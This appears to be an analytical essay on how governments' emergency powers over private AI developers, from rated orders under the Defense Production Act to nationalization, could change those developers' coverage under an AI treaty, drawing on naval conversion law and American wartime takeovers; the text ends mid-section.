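# Emergency powers over private AI developers and their effect on an AI treaty's coverage

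## How a private AI developer could change legal status during a treaty

Governments have legal powers over private companies that they rarely use in ordinary times. A government can use these powers to order a factory to put military contracts first, run a railway during a war, or nationalize a whole industry. Such a power is a standing power if the government can use it under existing law.

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train most of the world's strongest general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer is a company or body that trains such models, and governments can use standing powers over it as they can over a shipping line or a steelworks. Any international agreement on AI would have to settle which developers its duties cover, and one obvious way is to go by who owns or controls them. If a government signs such an agreement and takes charge of one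 of its own companies two years later, the company may move from one legal category to the other while the agreement is in force. Reclassification here means a change in a developer's status under a treaty, from private to state actor or back. A state actor is a body whose conduct a treaty, or international law in general, treats as the state's own.

### The argument in premises

1. A treaty sorts AI developers by owner, and gives private developers different duties from state ones.
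2. Governments can take control of private developers quickly.
3. Governments are likeliest to do so in a crisis.
4. So the treaty's coverage may change at the moment when coverage matters most.

No AI treaty in force appears to sort developers by owner, and it is uncertain whether any will. In November 2026 President Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that the announcement came without details of what the guardrails would look like or how they would apply. The argument therefore concerns how a treaty would work if its drafters chose this kind of rule, and it gives no reason to think that an existing treaty is failing.

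There is good evidence that a government can quickly impose orders on a private AI developer, but little evidence that it could quickly take one over. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic cannot verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The government took no shares or board seat. Seizing the company would have taken much longer. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a direct takeover of a leading lab would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that would be hard to resolve quickly.

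So a government can take control of a developer in a day without changing who owns it, while the powers that do change ownership are slow. A treaty's coverage could therefore change overnight if it depended on who controls the developer, but would seldom do so if it depended only on who holds the shares. This makes the second premise much stronger when it refers to control than when it refers to ownership.

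The evidence that a crisis would lead a government to take over a private AI developer consists mostly of forecasts. A June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review calls full nationalization a "crisis option" for Washington and lists events that could make it more likely, including a model that crosses a recognized threshold in cyber or biological capability, a major training run that officials learn about too late, and a Chinese breakthrough. For Beijing, the list includes a military confrontation over Taiwan and a private lab that becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance. This is one essayist's judgement, and neither government had nationalized a frontier developer when the essay appeared. The argument still matters because states would most want an AI treaty to hold during these same events.

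A private developer's legal status could also change without an emergency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a plan for a US-led allied partnership to build frontier AI, alongside an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a later phase, private developers could join the partnership outright, and chip makers could sell their most advanced chips to it first, or even to it alone. The number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. Negotiators who knew of such a plan could draft the treaty to account for it, but they would have no such warning of a takeover in a crisis.

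### Rules based on owner, use or development

An invented clause for each kind of rule makes the difference plain.

- **Owner-based rule.** Coverage depends on who owns or controls the developer. *"Each Party shall inspect every frontier developer in its territory, except those that the Party itself owns or controls."*
- **Use-based rule.** Coverage depends on what people use the AI system for. *"No Party shall launch a nuclear weapon on the decision of an AI system alone."*
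- **Development-based rule.** Coverage depends on the activity itself, whoever carries it out. *"No one in a Party's territory shall begin a training run above 10²⁷ operations without notifying the other Parties."*

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The figure is arbitrary. The words after "except" in the owner-based clause are a carve-out, which exempts some actors or activities from a treaty's duties.

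If a government takes charge of a company a week before inspectors arrive, the inspection is cancelled under the owner-based clause because the company now falls within the carve-out. The ban on automated launch still applies because it never depended on who built the system. The notification duty also still applies, since the size of the training run has not changed.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This commitment is use-based, though it is not a treaty. As Bessent described it, it applies whether the software comes from a private firm or an army laboratory.

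Use-based rules can have the same problem as owner-based rules. If a use-based treaty exempts military use, and a defence ministry takes over a company and turns its models to military work, those models leave the treaty much as they would under an owner-based rule. The cause is different, because the models' use has changed, but the other parties lose the same inspections. Development-based rules are the most robust in principle. However, a government that has just moved a lab under military control may ignore its continuing duty to notify. That is a failure of compliance, which needs a different remedy from a gap in coverage.

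### A takeover can remove duties or add them

The owner-based clause above exempts state developers, so a government that takes over a private developer also ends that company's treaty duties, including inspections. The government may not intend this if, for example, it stepped in to protect the company's model from theft. The duties return when the emergency passes and the owners get their company back, but no one will have inspected the models it trained in the meantime.

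If the clause instead covers only developers that a Party owns or controls, an emergency takeover widens the treaty's coverage. A company that had no duties under the treaty must admit inspectors as soon as the state takes control. A government with an urgent safety reason to take over a failing lab might therefore hold back, because it would have to accept foreign inspectors.

A government also gains by saying it controls a company under the draft that exempts state developers, and by denying it under the draft that binds only state developers. It can often make that denial believable. The Cairo Review expects the United States to settle on something like its defence industry, with private owners, classified work, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. A treaty that bound only state-owned developers would not cover such companies, even though the government would have most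 of the benefits of owning them.

China's government already steers private labs through licensing, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and the same essay concludes that it has less need to seize them formally. A strict control test might therefore class Chinese labs as state actors from the day the treaty entered into force, while American labs stayed private until an emergency. An emergency would then suddenly change the treaty's coverage mainly on the American side, and Chinese and American negotiators would have different reasons to care how the treaty defines "control".

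### How far state control can go

State control over a company comes in degrees. The table sets out five, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Step | Ownership | Daily control | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | No change | The company's managers | The company supplies what it agreed to supply, and can refuse the next contract |
| Threat | No change | The company's managers, under pressure | May change before any order exists |
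| Compulsion order | No change | The company's managers, except on the point in the order | The government fixes one matter, such as who must receive the product or who may not |
| Requisition or temporary administration | The owners usually keep title but lose the use of their property | Officials, or administrators whom the government appoints | The government sets it for as long as the measure lasts |
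| Nationalization | Passes to the state | The state and the managers it chooses | The state sets it, with no end date |

A compulsion order is a binding government order to a private company that leaves the company's ownership unchanged. Requisition is the compulsory taking or use of private property for a public need, usually with compensation. Nationalization transfers a company or industry into state ownership.

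A threat doesn't change a company's legal status, but it can change what the company does. One example is US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's warning to Anthropic in February 2026, which *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examines. If Anthropic had complied, the Pentagon would have obtained its terms without issuing an order, and the company's status under a treaty that classifies developers by owner would not have changed.

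The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was a blunt compulsion order. It specified who could not have the two models and left Anthropic's managers in charge of everything else. The United States has a precedent for temporary administration in finance. In 2008 it put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a government conservator, while private shareholders kept their shares.

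If the treaty defines status by whether a government "owns" a developer, status changes only at nationalization. If it uses "controls", status has very probably changed by the time officials are running the company, and the parties will argue about compulsion orders. They could disagree over whether a government controls a company when it dictates one delivery, or even most of them. Part-ownership would also cause disputes if the treaty used "owns" without a percentage, because the parties would quarrel over whether a tenth of the shares was enough. The US government already holds a stake in the chip maker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs.

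Some routes to state control do not involve these steps. A government may leave the companies alone and start its own AI project, an option that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists alongside nationalization and public-private partnership. Existing developers keep their legal status, but the new developer belongs to the state from the beginning. Or the government may monopolize the supply of chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a monopoly on computing resources could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project, which would come close to nationalization without the state taking over any company. A treaty that exempted state developers would then exempt all frontier training in the country.

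### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

If a treaty used the term "state actor" without defining it, lawyers would probably turn to the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The Commission wrote them to determine when a state is responsible for a breach of international law. They do not determine whom a treaty covers, so lawyers could apply them only by analogy.

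By default, the articles do not attribute private conduct to the state, but three of them are relevant to a company under government pressure. Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs to the state, so it would cover a developer that became a department of a ministry. Article 5 covers bodies outside the state's structure that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they act in that capacity. For example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it makes arrests, but not when it sells tickets. Article 8 covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct".

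An order to deliver a service can make that part of a company's work an act of the state without making the company a state actor. If a defence ministry orders a developer to supply a model that analyses satellite images, a tribunal could well treat the delivery as the state's act because it follows the state's instructions. The developer's homework app and its next training run remain private conduct because nobody ordered them.

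International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a private group before the group's conduct is attributed to it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had funded and supported. It declined to attribute all their conduct to the United States, and looked for effective control over the particular operations. In the Tadić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control", under which the state had to take part in planning and supervising military operations, not only supply money and equipment. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with a different question, individual criminal guilt, and left the degree of control to the facts of each case. A lab that depends on defence contracts for its income looks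 more like the contras than like an army unit, and under the Nicaragua test that dependence would not be enough to attribute its conduct to the state.

International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, unless the company is exercising public powers or the state is using its ownership to bring about a particular result. General law therefore attributes a company's conduct to the state one act at a time, whereas a treaty rule based on ownership would change the whole company's status at once. Treaty drafters can adopt such a rule, but they have to write it into the treaty.

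Under the articles, a government that seizes a lab is not automatically responsible for the lab's earlier training runs, which were private when they happened. Article 11 makes it responsible for them if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges and adopts them as its own. A ministry that took over a lab might meet this test by publicly claiming credit for a model the lab had trained in breach of the treaty's limits.

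## 1907 to 1945: merchant ships, railways and factories taken into state service

States first wrote treaty rules of this kind for privately owned ships. A fast liner could carry mail one month and hunt enemy merchant ships the next, with the same hull and engines. This change of status mattered to every other country, because a warship may stop and search neutral ships but must keep out of some waters that a merchant ship may enter.

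### The voyage of the Peterburg and the Smolensk

Governments had long licensed private captains to capture enemy shipping, a practice called privateering. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 abolished it among the states that signed, and navies then looked for other ways to use private ships in wartime. The English lawyer Higgins describes several in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*. From 1887 Britain paid Cunard, White Star and other lines an annual subsidy. In return, the companies agreed to sell or charter certain fast ships to the government at a fixed price and on short notice, and to build new ones to plans that the Admiralty approved. The United States made similar agreements in 1892 and used the ships against Spain in 1898. In Russia, a patriotic association raised money to buy fast ships and founded the Volunteer Navy. In peacetime most of its ships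 carried ordinary cargo under the merchant flag, though their captains held naval commissions.

In July 1904, during Russia's war with Japan, two ships of this Volunteer Navy, the Peterburg and the Smolensk, left the Black Sea through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. Treaties closed these straits to warships, but the two ships flew the merchant flag. They kept that flag through the Suez Canal, then switched to Russian naval colours, and the Peterburg seized a British mail ship, the Malacca, in the Red Sea. After strong British protests, Russia took the two ships out of naval service and agreed to return the vessels they had captured.

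Russia had used the ships' private status to get them through the straits and their military status to capture the Malacca. A government could do something similar under an owner-based AI treaty. For example, it could leave a developer private until it had bought and received foreign chips that state laboratories were not allowed to buy, and then take it over.

### The conditions in the Seventh Hague Convention

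The voyage was the immediate reason why the Second Hague Peace Conference took up the subject in 1907. The delegates quickly agreed that a state may convert merchant ships, and they had little trouble agreeing on what a converted ship must be like. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships* gives the conditions:

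- Article 1: the ship is under the "direct authority, immediate control, and responsibility" of the state whose flag it flies.
- Article 2: it bears the outward marks of that state's warships.
- Article 3: its commander is in the service of the state and holds a proper commission, and his name is on the navy's list of officers.
- Article 4: the crew is under military discipline.
- Article 5: the ship observes the laws and customs of war.
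- Article 6: the state announces the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible.

These conditions require the state to command the ship directly, whoever owns it. A liner that still belonged to Cunard could be a warship if a naval officer commanded it, but a state-owned cargo ship with a civilian captain could not. A state that claimed a warship's rights for a ship also had to answer for what the ship did. If an AI treaty borrowed this rule, a government could move a developer out of the private category only by running it and accepting responsibility for its conduct. That would discourage governments from claiming control merely to escape inspections.

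The conditions were weaker on proof of conversion. Higgins records that the delegates rejected a proposal to make the commander carry his commission and papers showing that the ship had been properly converted. Article 6 sets no deadline for announcing a conversion beyond "as soon as possible", so a neutral captain might meet a converted ship before his own government had read of the conversion.

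Under Article 7, the convention also applied only if every state fighting in the war was a party to it. *The Hague Convention (VII) of 1907* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 1915) lists Serbia, Montenegro and Turkey among the states that had signed but not ratified it. All three were at war by the end of 1914, so by its own terms the convention did not bind Britain, Germany or any other state in the First World War, although the main naval powers of Europe had ratified it. An AI treaty with such a clause would not apply in a conflict if even one small state fighting in it had not joined the treaty.

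### Place, duration and the meaning of "warship"

The delegates could not agree on where a conversion could take place. The British delegate, Lord Reay, wanted to allow it only in a port of the ship's own country. Because warships could search neutral vessels, he argued, neutrals had a right to know which ships were warships, and they could not know this if any merchant ship could become one in mid-ocean. Germany, Russia and France replied that no existing rule forbade conversion on the high seas. A navy could already turn a captured enemy ship into a warship at sea by putting an officer and crew aboard, and they saw no reason to treat its own country's merchant ships differently.

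Italy proposed a compromise under which merchant ships already away from home waters when war broke out could convert to warships at sea, but ships that left later could not. Nine states voted for this and seven against. The opponents included Germany, France and Russia, whose agreement any rule would have needed. The delegates therefore wrote into the preamble that the place of conversion "remains outside the scope of this agreement". Turkey, whose straits the Russian ships had used, signed with the reservation that it would not recognize as warships any vessels that converted in its waters or on the high seas after sailing under a merchant flag.

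States also failed to agree on how long a conversion lasted. Austria-Hungary wanted a converted ship to remain a warship until the end of the war. Otherwise a ship could leave a neutral port as a warship, convert back at sea, and return a few hours later as a merchant ship to take on supplies that a warship could not have. A naval conference in London in 1908 and 1909 came close to agreement on this point, but gave up because it could not settle the larger question of conversion at sea. The third point left unsettled was the meaning of "warship". Lord Reay proposed that the term include the colliers, repair ships and transports that keep a fleet at sea, but withdrew the proposal when others objected.

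An official paper of 1911, held by the National Library of New Zealand, conceded that Britain could cite no recognized rule against converting merchant ships into warships at sea. The states had agreed on the requirements a converted ship had to meet, but left each government free to choose when to convert a ship and when to convert it back. An AI treaty that carefully defined "state developer" could leave the same gap if it had no rule on how often a developer may change status or how soon it may change back.

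### Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan agreed by treaty to cap the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers and capital ships (the largest warships). Merchant ships did not count towards these totals, so a country could have built liners that needed only guns to become warships. To prevent this, Article XIV banned peacetime preparations to install weapons on merchant ships in order to convert them into warships (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in the Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States). The only exception was stiffening decks to mount guns of up to 6 inches (152 millimetres) in calibre.

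A gun's recoil can damage an ordinary deck, so the deck must be stiffened first, which is slow structural work that a navy would want done before a war. The exception for stiffening let each country prepare its liners for guns that could sink other merchant ships, though the same treaty allowed cruisers to carry guns of up to 8 inches.

Article XIV is close to what the previous section called a development-based rule. It restricts the work done on a ship, whoever owns it, so a change of owner would not have lifted the ban. It limits how ready a private ship may be for conversion, which slows conversion but does not forbid it. A comparable AI clause might limit how far a private developer could adapt its models for weapons control in peacetime, without trying to forbid wartime takeovers, which no government would renounce.

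State control did matter in Article XI, which limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons. Troop transports and similar vessels were exempt unless a government had taken control of them in peacetime for fighting purposes. A government could requisition a large liner as a transport after war began and keep the exemption, so the ship's legal position depended on when the government took control as well as whether it did.

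A party at war could suspend most of its obligations, including Article XIV, after giving notice. Suspension did not immediately undo the treaty's effect, because a merchant ship whose decks had not been stiffened when war began still needed that work. A duty to admit inspectors has no such lasting effect, because once a party suspends it, the other parties can no longer see what happens.

### American takeovers of radio, railways and telephones

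The US Navy was running private radio stations before the United States entered the First World War. It took over the station at Sayville, New York, in July 1915 so that its censors could keep messages to and from Germany neutral (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). The owners still kept the accounts and received the revenue. The American Marconi company had resisted censorship in 1914, saying the Navy had no legal power to impose it, and the Navy closed the company's station at Siasconsett for almost four months.

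Congress declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. The Office of the Historian's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) shows that President Woodrow Wilson used the Radio Act of 1912 to order the takeover of radio stations the same day, with immediate effect. The Navy could take whichever stations it needed, "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and close the rest. The Navy had 55 stations at the start of that year and took 59 commercial ones under the order, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Ten days after the order, the Secretary of the Navy told owners to dismantle all stations that the government was not operating or have them confiscated, according to a news report in Utah Digital Newspapers.

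Wilson first tried to coordinate the railways voluntarily through a committee of railway executives. Sending traffic by the most useful route shifted income from some companies to others, and the committee had no authority to compensate those that lost. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), Wilson gave this as a reason for using his powers to take control, and said that every other great government in the war had already taken similar control.

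President Wilson took over the railways under an army funding act of August 1916, which let the president take control of transport systems in time of war. His proclamation (Wilson, 1917) is dated 26 December 1917, and control passed at noon on 28 December "without further act or notice". William McAdoo, who was also Secretary of the Treasury, became Director General of Railroads. The companies' boards, officers and employees were to carry on in the companies' names until he ordered otherwise. The companies could keep paying regular dividends, and the government offered each one an annual payment close to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917.

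For accounting purposes, however, control began at midnight on 31 December, so a single takeover had two starting dates three and a half days apart. If a treaty made a company's duties depend on state control, the parties could argue about which date counted.

The government next took over the telephone and telegraph systems, in the summer of 1918. The president had no suitable standing power, so Congress created one by joint resolution on 16 July (listed in Lewis (1931), *Radio Laws of the U S*). Wilson issued a proclamation on 22 July, and control passed to the government at the end of the month. The lack of a standing power had delayed the takeover by about two weeks, which suggests that a treaty cannot rely on a country's existing statutes to show what its government could do in a crisis.

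The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, took charge of the wires. Theodore Vail, president of the Bell telephone system from 1907 to 1919 (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2013), stayed in his post. He had told the Navy in 1916 that the company would gladly put its system at the government's service. Burleson used his position for more than the war, and *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) argues that his policy of merging rival telephone companies did much to restore Bell's monopoly. It is also doubtful that the war required the takeover. *Government takeover of all telephone systems* (Purple Motes, 2010), a blog post by an economist at the US communications regulator, finds no specific wartime need that clearly justified taking every telephone system in the country.

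All these systems returned to private hands, but only well after the armistice of November 1918. The telephones went back around 1 August 1919. WCCARA's *100 Years of Radio History*, by an amateur radio group, dates the return of the commercial radio stations to 29 February 1920, and *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* gives 1 March 1920 for the railways, which by then had more than two million workers under federal direction. By the time the Navy gave up the radio stations, American Marconi, which it had once fought over censorship, no longer owned its stations because the new Radio Corporation of America had bought its assets.

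### Owners and managers under state control

The railways and telephones show that a government can take control of an industry in days while shareholders keep their property and most managers keep their jobs. The Navy controlled the radio stations more directly, often replacing the company's operators with its own. In every case, the legal change came before any change that passengers or callers would have noticed.

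All of these companies would have changed status at a fixed hour under a treaty that used the word "controls", but none would have under one that used "owns". Janson and Yoo call the telephone episode an "experiment with government ownership", although private investors still held the shares. Since two scholars with no stake in the answer use "ownership" this loosely, governments with an interest in the outcome would contest its meaning.

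The 1916 act remained in force after the war for which Wilson used it, and President Truman cited it some thirty years later in *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (Truman Library).

### Factory seizures in the Second World War

During the Second World War the US government took over dozens of plants, mines and transport companies, mostly to end labour disputes that threatened production. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 authorised the president to do this when a strike or other labour dispute interrupted war production. Usually an army or navy officer took formal charge, the existing managers kept the plant running, and the government handed it back when the dispute ended.

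Sewell Avery, chairman of the Chicago mail-order and retail company Montgomery Ward, refused to obey a National War Labor Board order to extend the company's contract with a union. In April 1944 President Roosevelt had the company's Chicago operations seized, and when Avery would not leave his office, two soldiers carried him out. The government returned the business in May, but the dispute continued, and in December Roosevelt ordered the army to take over the company's properties in seven cities.

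The company argued that the act covered businesses that produced goods, while Ward only sold them. A federal judge agreed in January 1945, an appeals court reversed him in June, and the army left in October before the Supreme Court had decided the case. The army had run the properties for most of a year without a final ruling on whether the seizure was lawful. The same question about presidential power arose again with the steel seizure of 1952.

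The case qualifies the lesson of the railways, because it shows that a government can take over a resisting company as quickly as a willing one but cannot count on the managers' help afterwards. This would matter more at a frontier developer than at a department store, because few people outside the company would know how to run its training systems. The second seizure also covered only some of Ward's properties. A government could likewise take one data centre from a developer and leave the rest, and a treaty that classified whole companies would have no suitable category for a developer partly under state control.

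### How far the comparison with ships holds

Outsiders can see a warship's guns and naval crew, and a ship can only be in one place at a time. But if a government redirected an AI model to military work, outsiders might see no change. The same model could answer schoolchildren's questions and analyse targets on the same day, on computers in the same building, and satellite photographs of the building would not show what the computers were being used for.

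The voyage of the Peterburg shows that this difference, though real, is easy to overstate. The officials who let the ship through the straits could see it, but nothing about its hull showed that Russia meant to use it as a warship. The Hague conditions of flag, commission and published list made a change in legal status visible when the ship's appearance did not.

Some of those conditions would carry over to AI. On the day it took control of a developer, a government could name the official in charge and announce the takeover in a public list. The condition requiring outward marks would be harder to apply. A ship flying a false flag risked discovery whenever another ship came close or sent a boarding party. If a government redirected a model, other governments would have to rely on its announcement unless inspectors could examine the developer's contracts and the records of what its computers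 had been doing.

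## 1950 to 2026: the Defense Production Act and other American powers

By 1950 the wartime law behind many of the factory seizures had expired. When North Korea invaded South Korea that June, President Truman asked Congress for new powers over industry, and in September Congress passed the Defense Production Act. It is still the main American law for giving orders to private companies, but since 1953 it has not allowed the government to seize them. The powers to seize companies are in older statutes that presidents rarely use.

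### The seven titles of the Act

Congress divided the Act into seven titles, of which three are left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for defence orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
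| III | Loans, purchases and other aid to expand production | Expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controls on consumer and property credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, information-gathering, agreements among companies, review of foreign investment | Partly permanent; the rest expires with Titles I and III |

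Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials, and the facilities needed to make them. He first had to determine that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted all other ways to get the property on fair terms. The government then owed the owner just compensation. Congress let the title lapse a few weeks before the Korean armistice and has not replaced it. The title would have been useful to a government that wanted a frontier developer's computers, because servers are equipment and data centres are facilities.

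Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidise them or promise to buy what they make. The Act normally requires findings and notice to Congress first, but the president can waive many of these steps to avert a shortfall that would severely harm national defence. President Trump did so for five parts of the energy industry on a single day in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*.

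The government can also use Title III to become a shareholder. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which put the department on course to become its largest shareholder. The company cited section 303 of the Act as the legal basis, but the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the section does not expressly mention buying shares. A developer short of money could agree to a similar deal and might then be reclassified under an ownership test, without any emergency or compulsion.

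Title VII defines "national defense", a term on which the rest of the Act depends. Congress has widened the definition over the years to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. The title also lets competing companies cooperate under government supervision with some protection from antitrust law. Trump used this power for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

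Critics think the Act has grown far beyond its purpose. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". The budget figures partly support this view. Congress appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act's programmes between fiscal year 2020 and the summer of 2026, and the Defense Department then asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

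### How a rated order works

A rated order is a US government order that a company must accept and fill before unrated commercial orders. For example, if the Air Force places a rated order for radar system servers with a manufacturer that is busy with unrated commercial orders, the manufacturer must fill the Air Force's order first.

1. The Defense Department decides that the radar programme promotes the national defence. The Energy and Homeland Security departments can make the same decision for programmes in their own fields.
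2. The Air Force places the order with authority from the Commerce Department. An executive order of 2012 put Commerce in charge of most industrial goods and services, and gave other departments food, energy, health supplies, civil transport and water. Commerce wrote the rules for its share, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. It lets the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the General Services Administration place rated orders.
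3. The order carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the regulation applies. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date. The rating is either DO or DX, followed by a symbol for the programme, such as A7 for electronic and communications equipment. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense decides which programmes may use DX.
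4. The manufacturer has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. Some emergency orders can demand an answer within 12 hours if a disaster is imminent, or 6 if it has already happened.
5. The manufacturer moves the servers up its schedule and puts the same rating on its own orders for chips and power supplies. Its suppliers do the same with theirs.
6. If the manufacturer later finds that it will miss the date, it must tell the Air Force at once and give the reason.

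Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a manufacturer must reject a rated order if it cannot meet the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject a DO order that would delay any rated order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay a DX order it has already accepted.

In other cases the manufacturer may choose to refuse an order. It may refuse a customer who will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or an order for an item or service it does not provide. It may also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years. It may refuse a private contractor that makes the item itself, but it may not refuse the government on that ground. It may also refuse if filling the order would break another Commerce Department order under the Act. The rules do not list disapproval of the customer or of the intended use as a ground for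 refusal, so a company with moral objections to military work would have to argue that the government wants a product the company does not sell, or that the government rejects the company's normal terms.

A company can ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of undue hardship, but it must keep complying while it waits for an answer. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company. Prison for its managers matters more, as does the government's power to seek an injunction, because a company that defies one is in contempt of court.

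Section 707 of the Act also protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from liability for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from obeying it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If a bank sues the manufacturer for delivering its servers late, the manufacturer can answer that the Air Force's order came first. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange had settled claims by Vietnam veterans and wanted the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court held that section 707 gave a company a defence against a lawsuit, but no right to reimbursement from the government.

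Section 707 makes it legally safer for a company to obey an order than to refuse it, so a government will often secure compliance without a court case. Other governments may therefore learn little about such orders, since a company that complies has no reason to contest them publicly.

The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly in peacetime and for ordinary supplies. A treaty that counted every company with a rated order as state-controlled would therefore reclassify much of American manufacturing.

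### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

Title I contains three powers that people often confuse. Priority changes the order in which a company does work it has already agreed to do. If a server manufacturer has signed contracts with the Air Force and a bank, priority puts the Air Force's contract first.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a manufacturer to accept a military order that it is capable of filling, even if it has never wanted military customers. This compelled acceptance creates a contract. The Act excludes employment contracts, so although the government can make a company sell servers, it cannot make an engineer work there.

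Allocation lets the government decide how materials, services and facilities are used across a market. Commerce could tell the manufacturer to reserve a third of its capacity for future defence orders. It could also order the company to take or stop a particular action, or limit how many servers a given programme may receive. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep some masks and gloves from leaving the country during the COVID-19 pandemic.

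Allocation has an extra safeguard. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find:

- that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence;
- that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution so badly as to cause "appreciable hardship".

The 2012 executive order lets a department make these findings, but only with the president's approval. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for every use of Title I. However, section 101(b) of the Act requires them only for control of "the general distribution of any material in the marketplace", so an order to one company for one batch of servers doesn't need them.

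An allocation order could decide who gets most of a company's output for months. Negotiators who wanted "controls" to cover some compulsion orders could therefore defend a line drawn at allocation orders more easily than one drawn at the first rated order.

### Youngstown v. Sawyer

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers called a nationwide strike over pay. Truman feared the army would run short of weapons. A few hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

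The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and the president's position as commander in chief did not let him take private property to stop a strike. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

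Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson. He thought that a president's power depended on what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president has his own powers plus all those that Congress can delegate, and is at his strongest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
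- If the action goes against the will of Congress, the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter. His power is then "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had used none of them. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let the government ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days. Truman's lawyers argued that the union had already postponed its strike for longer than that while a government board studied the dispute. Title II of the Defense Production Act, then in force, let the government condemn the mills through the courts, but the lawyers called that process too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the president seize a plant whose owner had failed to fill a compulsory military order, but Truman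 had placed no such orders with the steel companies. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman largely because he had ignored the procedures that Congress had provided.

*Youngstown* makes American conduct easier for other governments to predict, because a president who wants to take over a company needs a statute, and a treaty partner can read the statutes. But the ruling came eight weeks after the seizure, and the government held the steel mills for most of that time.

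If a treaty's coverage had depended on who controlled a company, its parties could have disputed the steel companies' status during those weeks, when the government held the mills without lawful power to do so. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility suggests an answer, because it attributes an official body's conduct to the state even when that body exceeds its authority. A treaty could likewise base coverage on who was in control, whether or not a national court later found that control lawful.

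### The laws that still allow possession

Section 18 is still in force, as are several other laws that let the president take possession of private property. These laws differ in what must happen before the president can use them and in what property can be taken.

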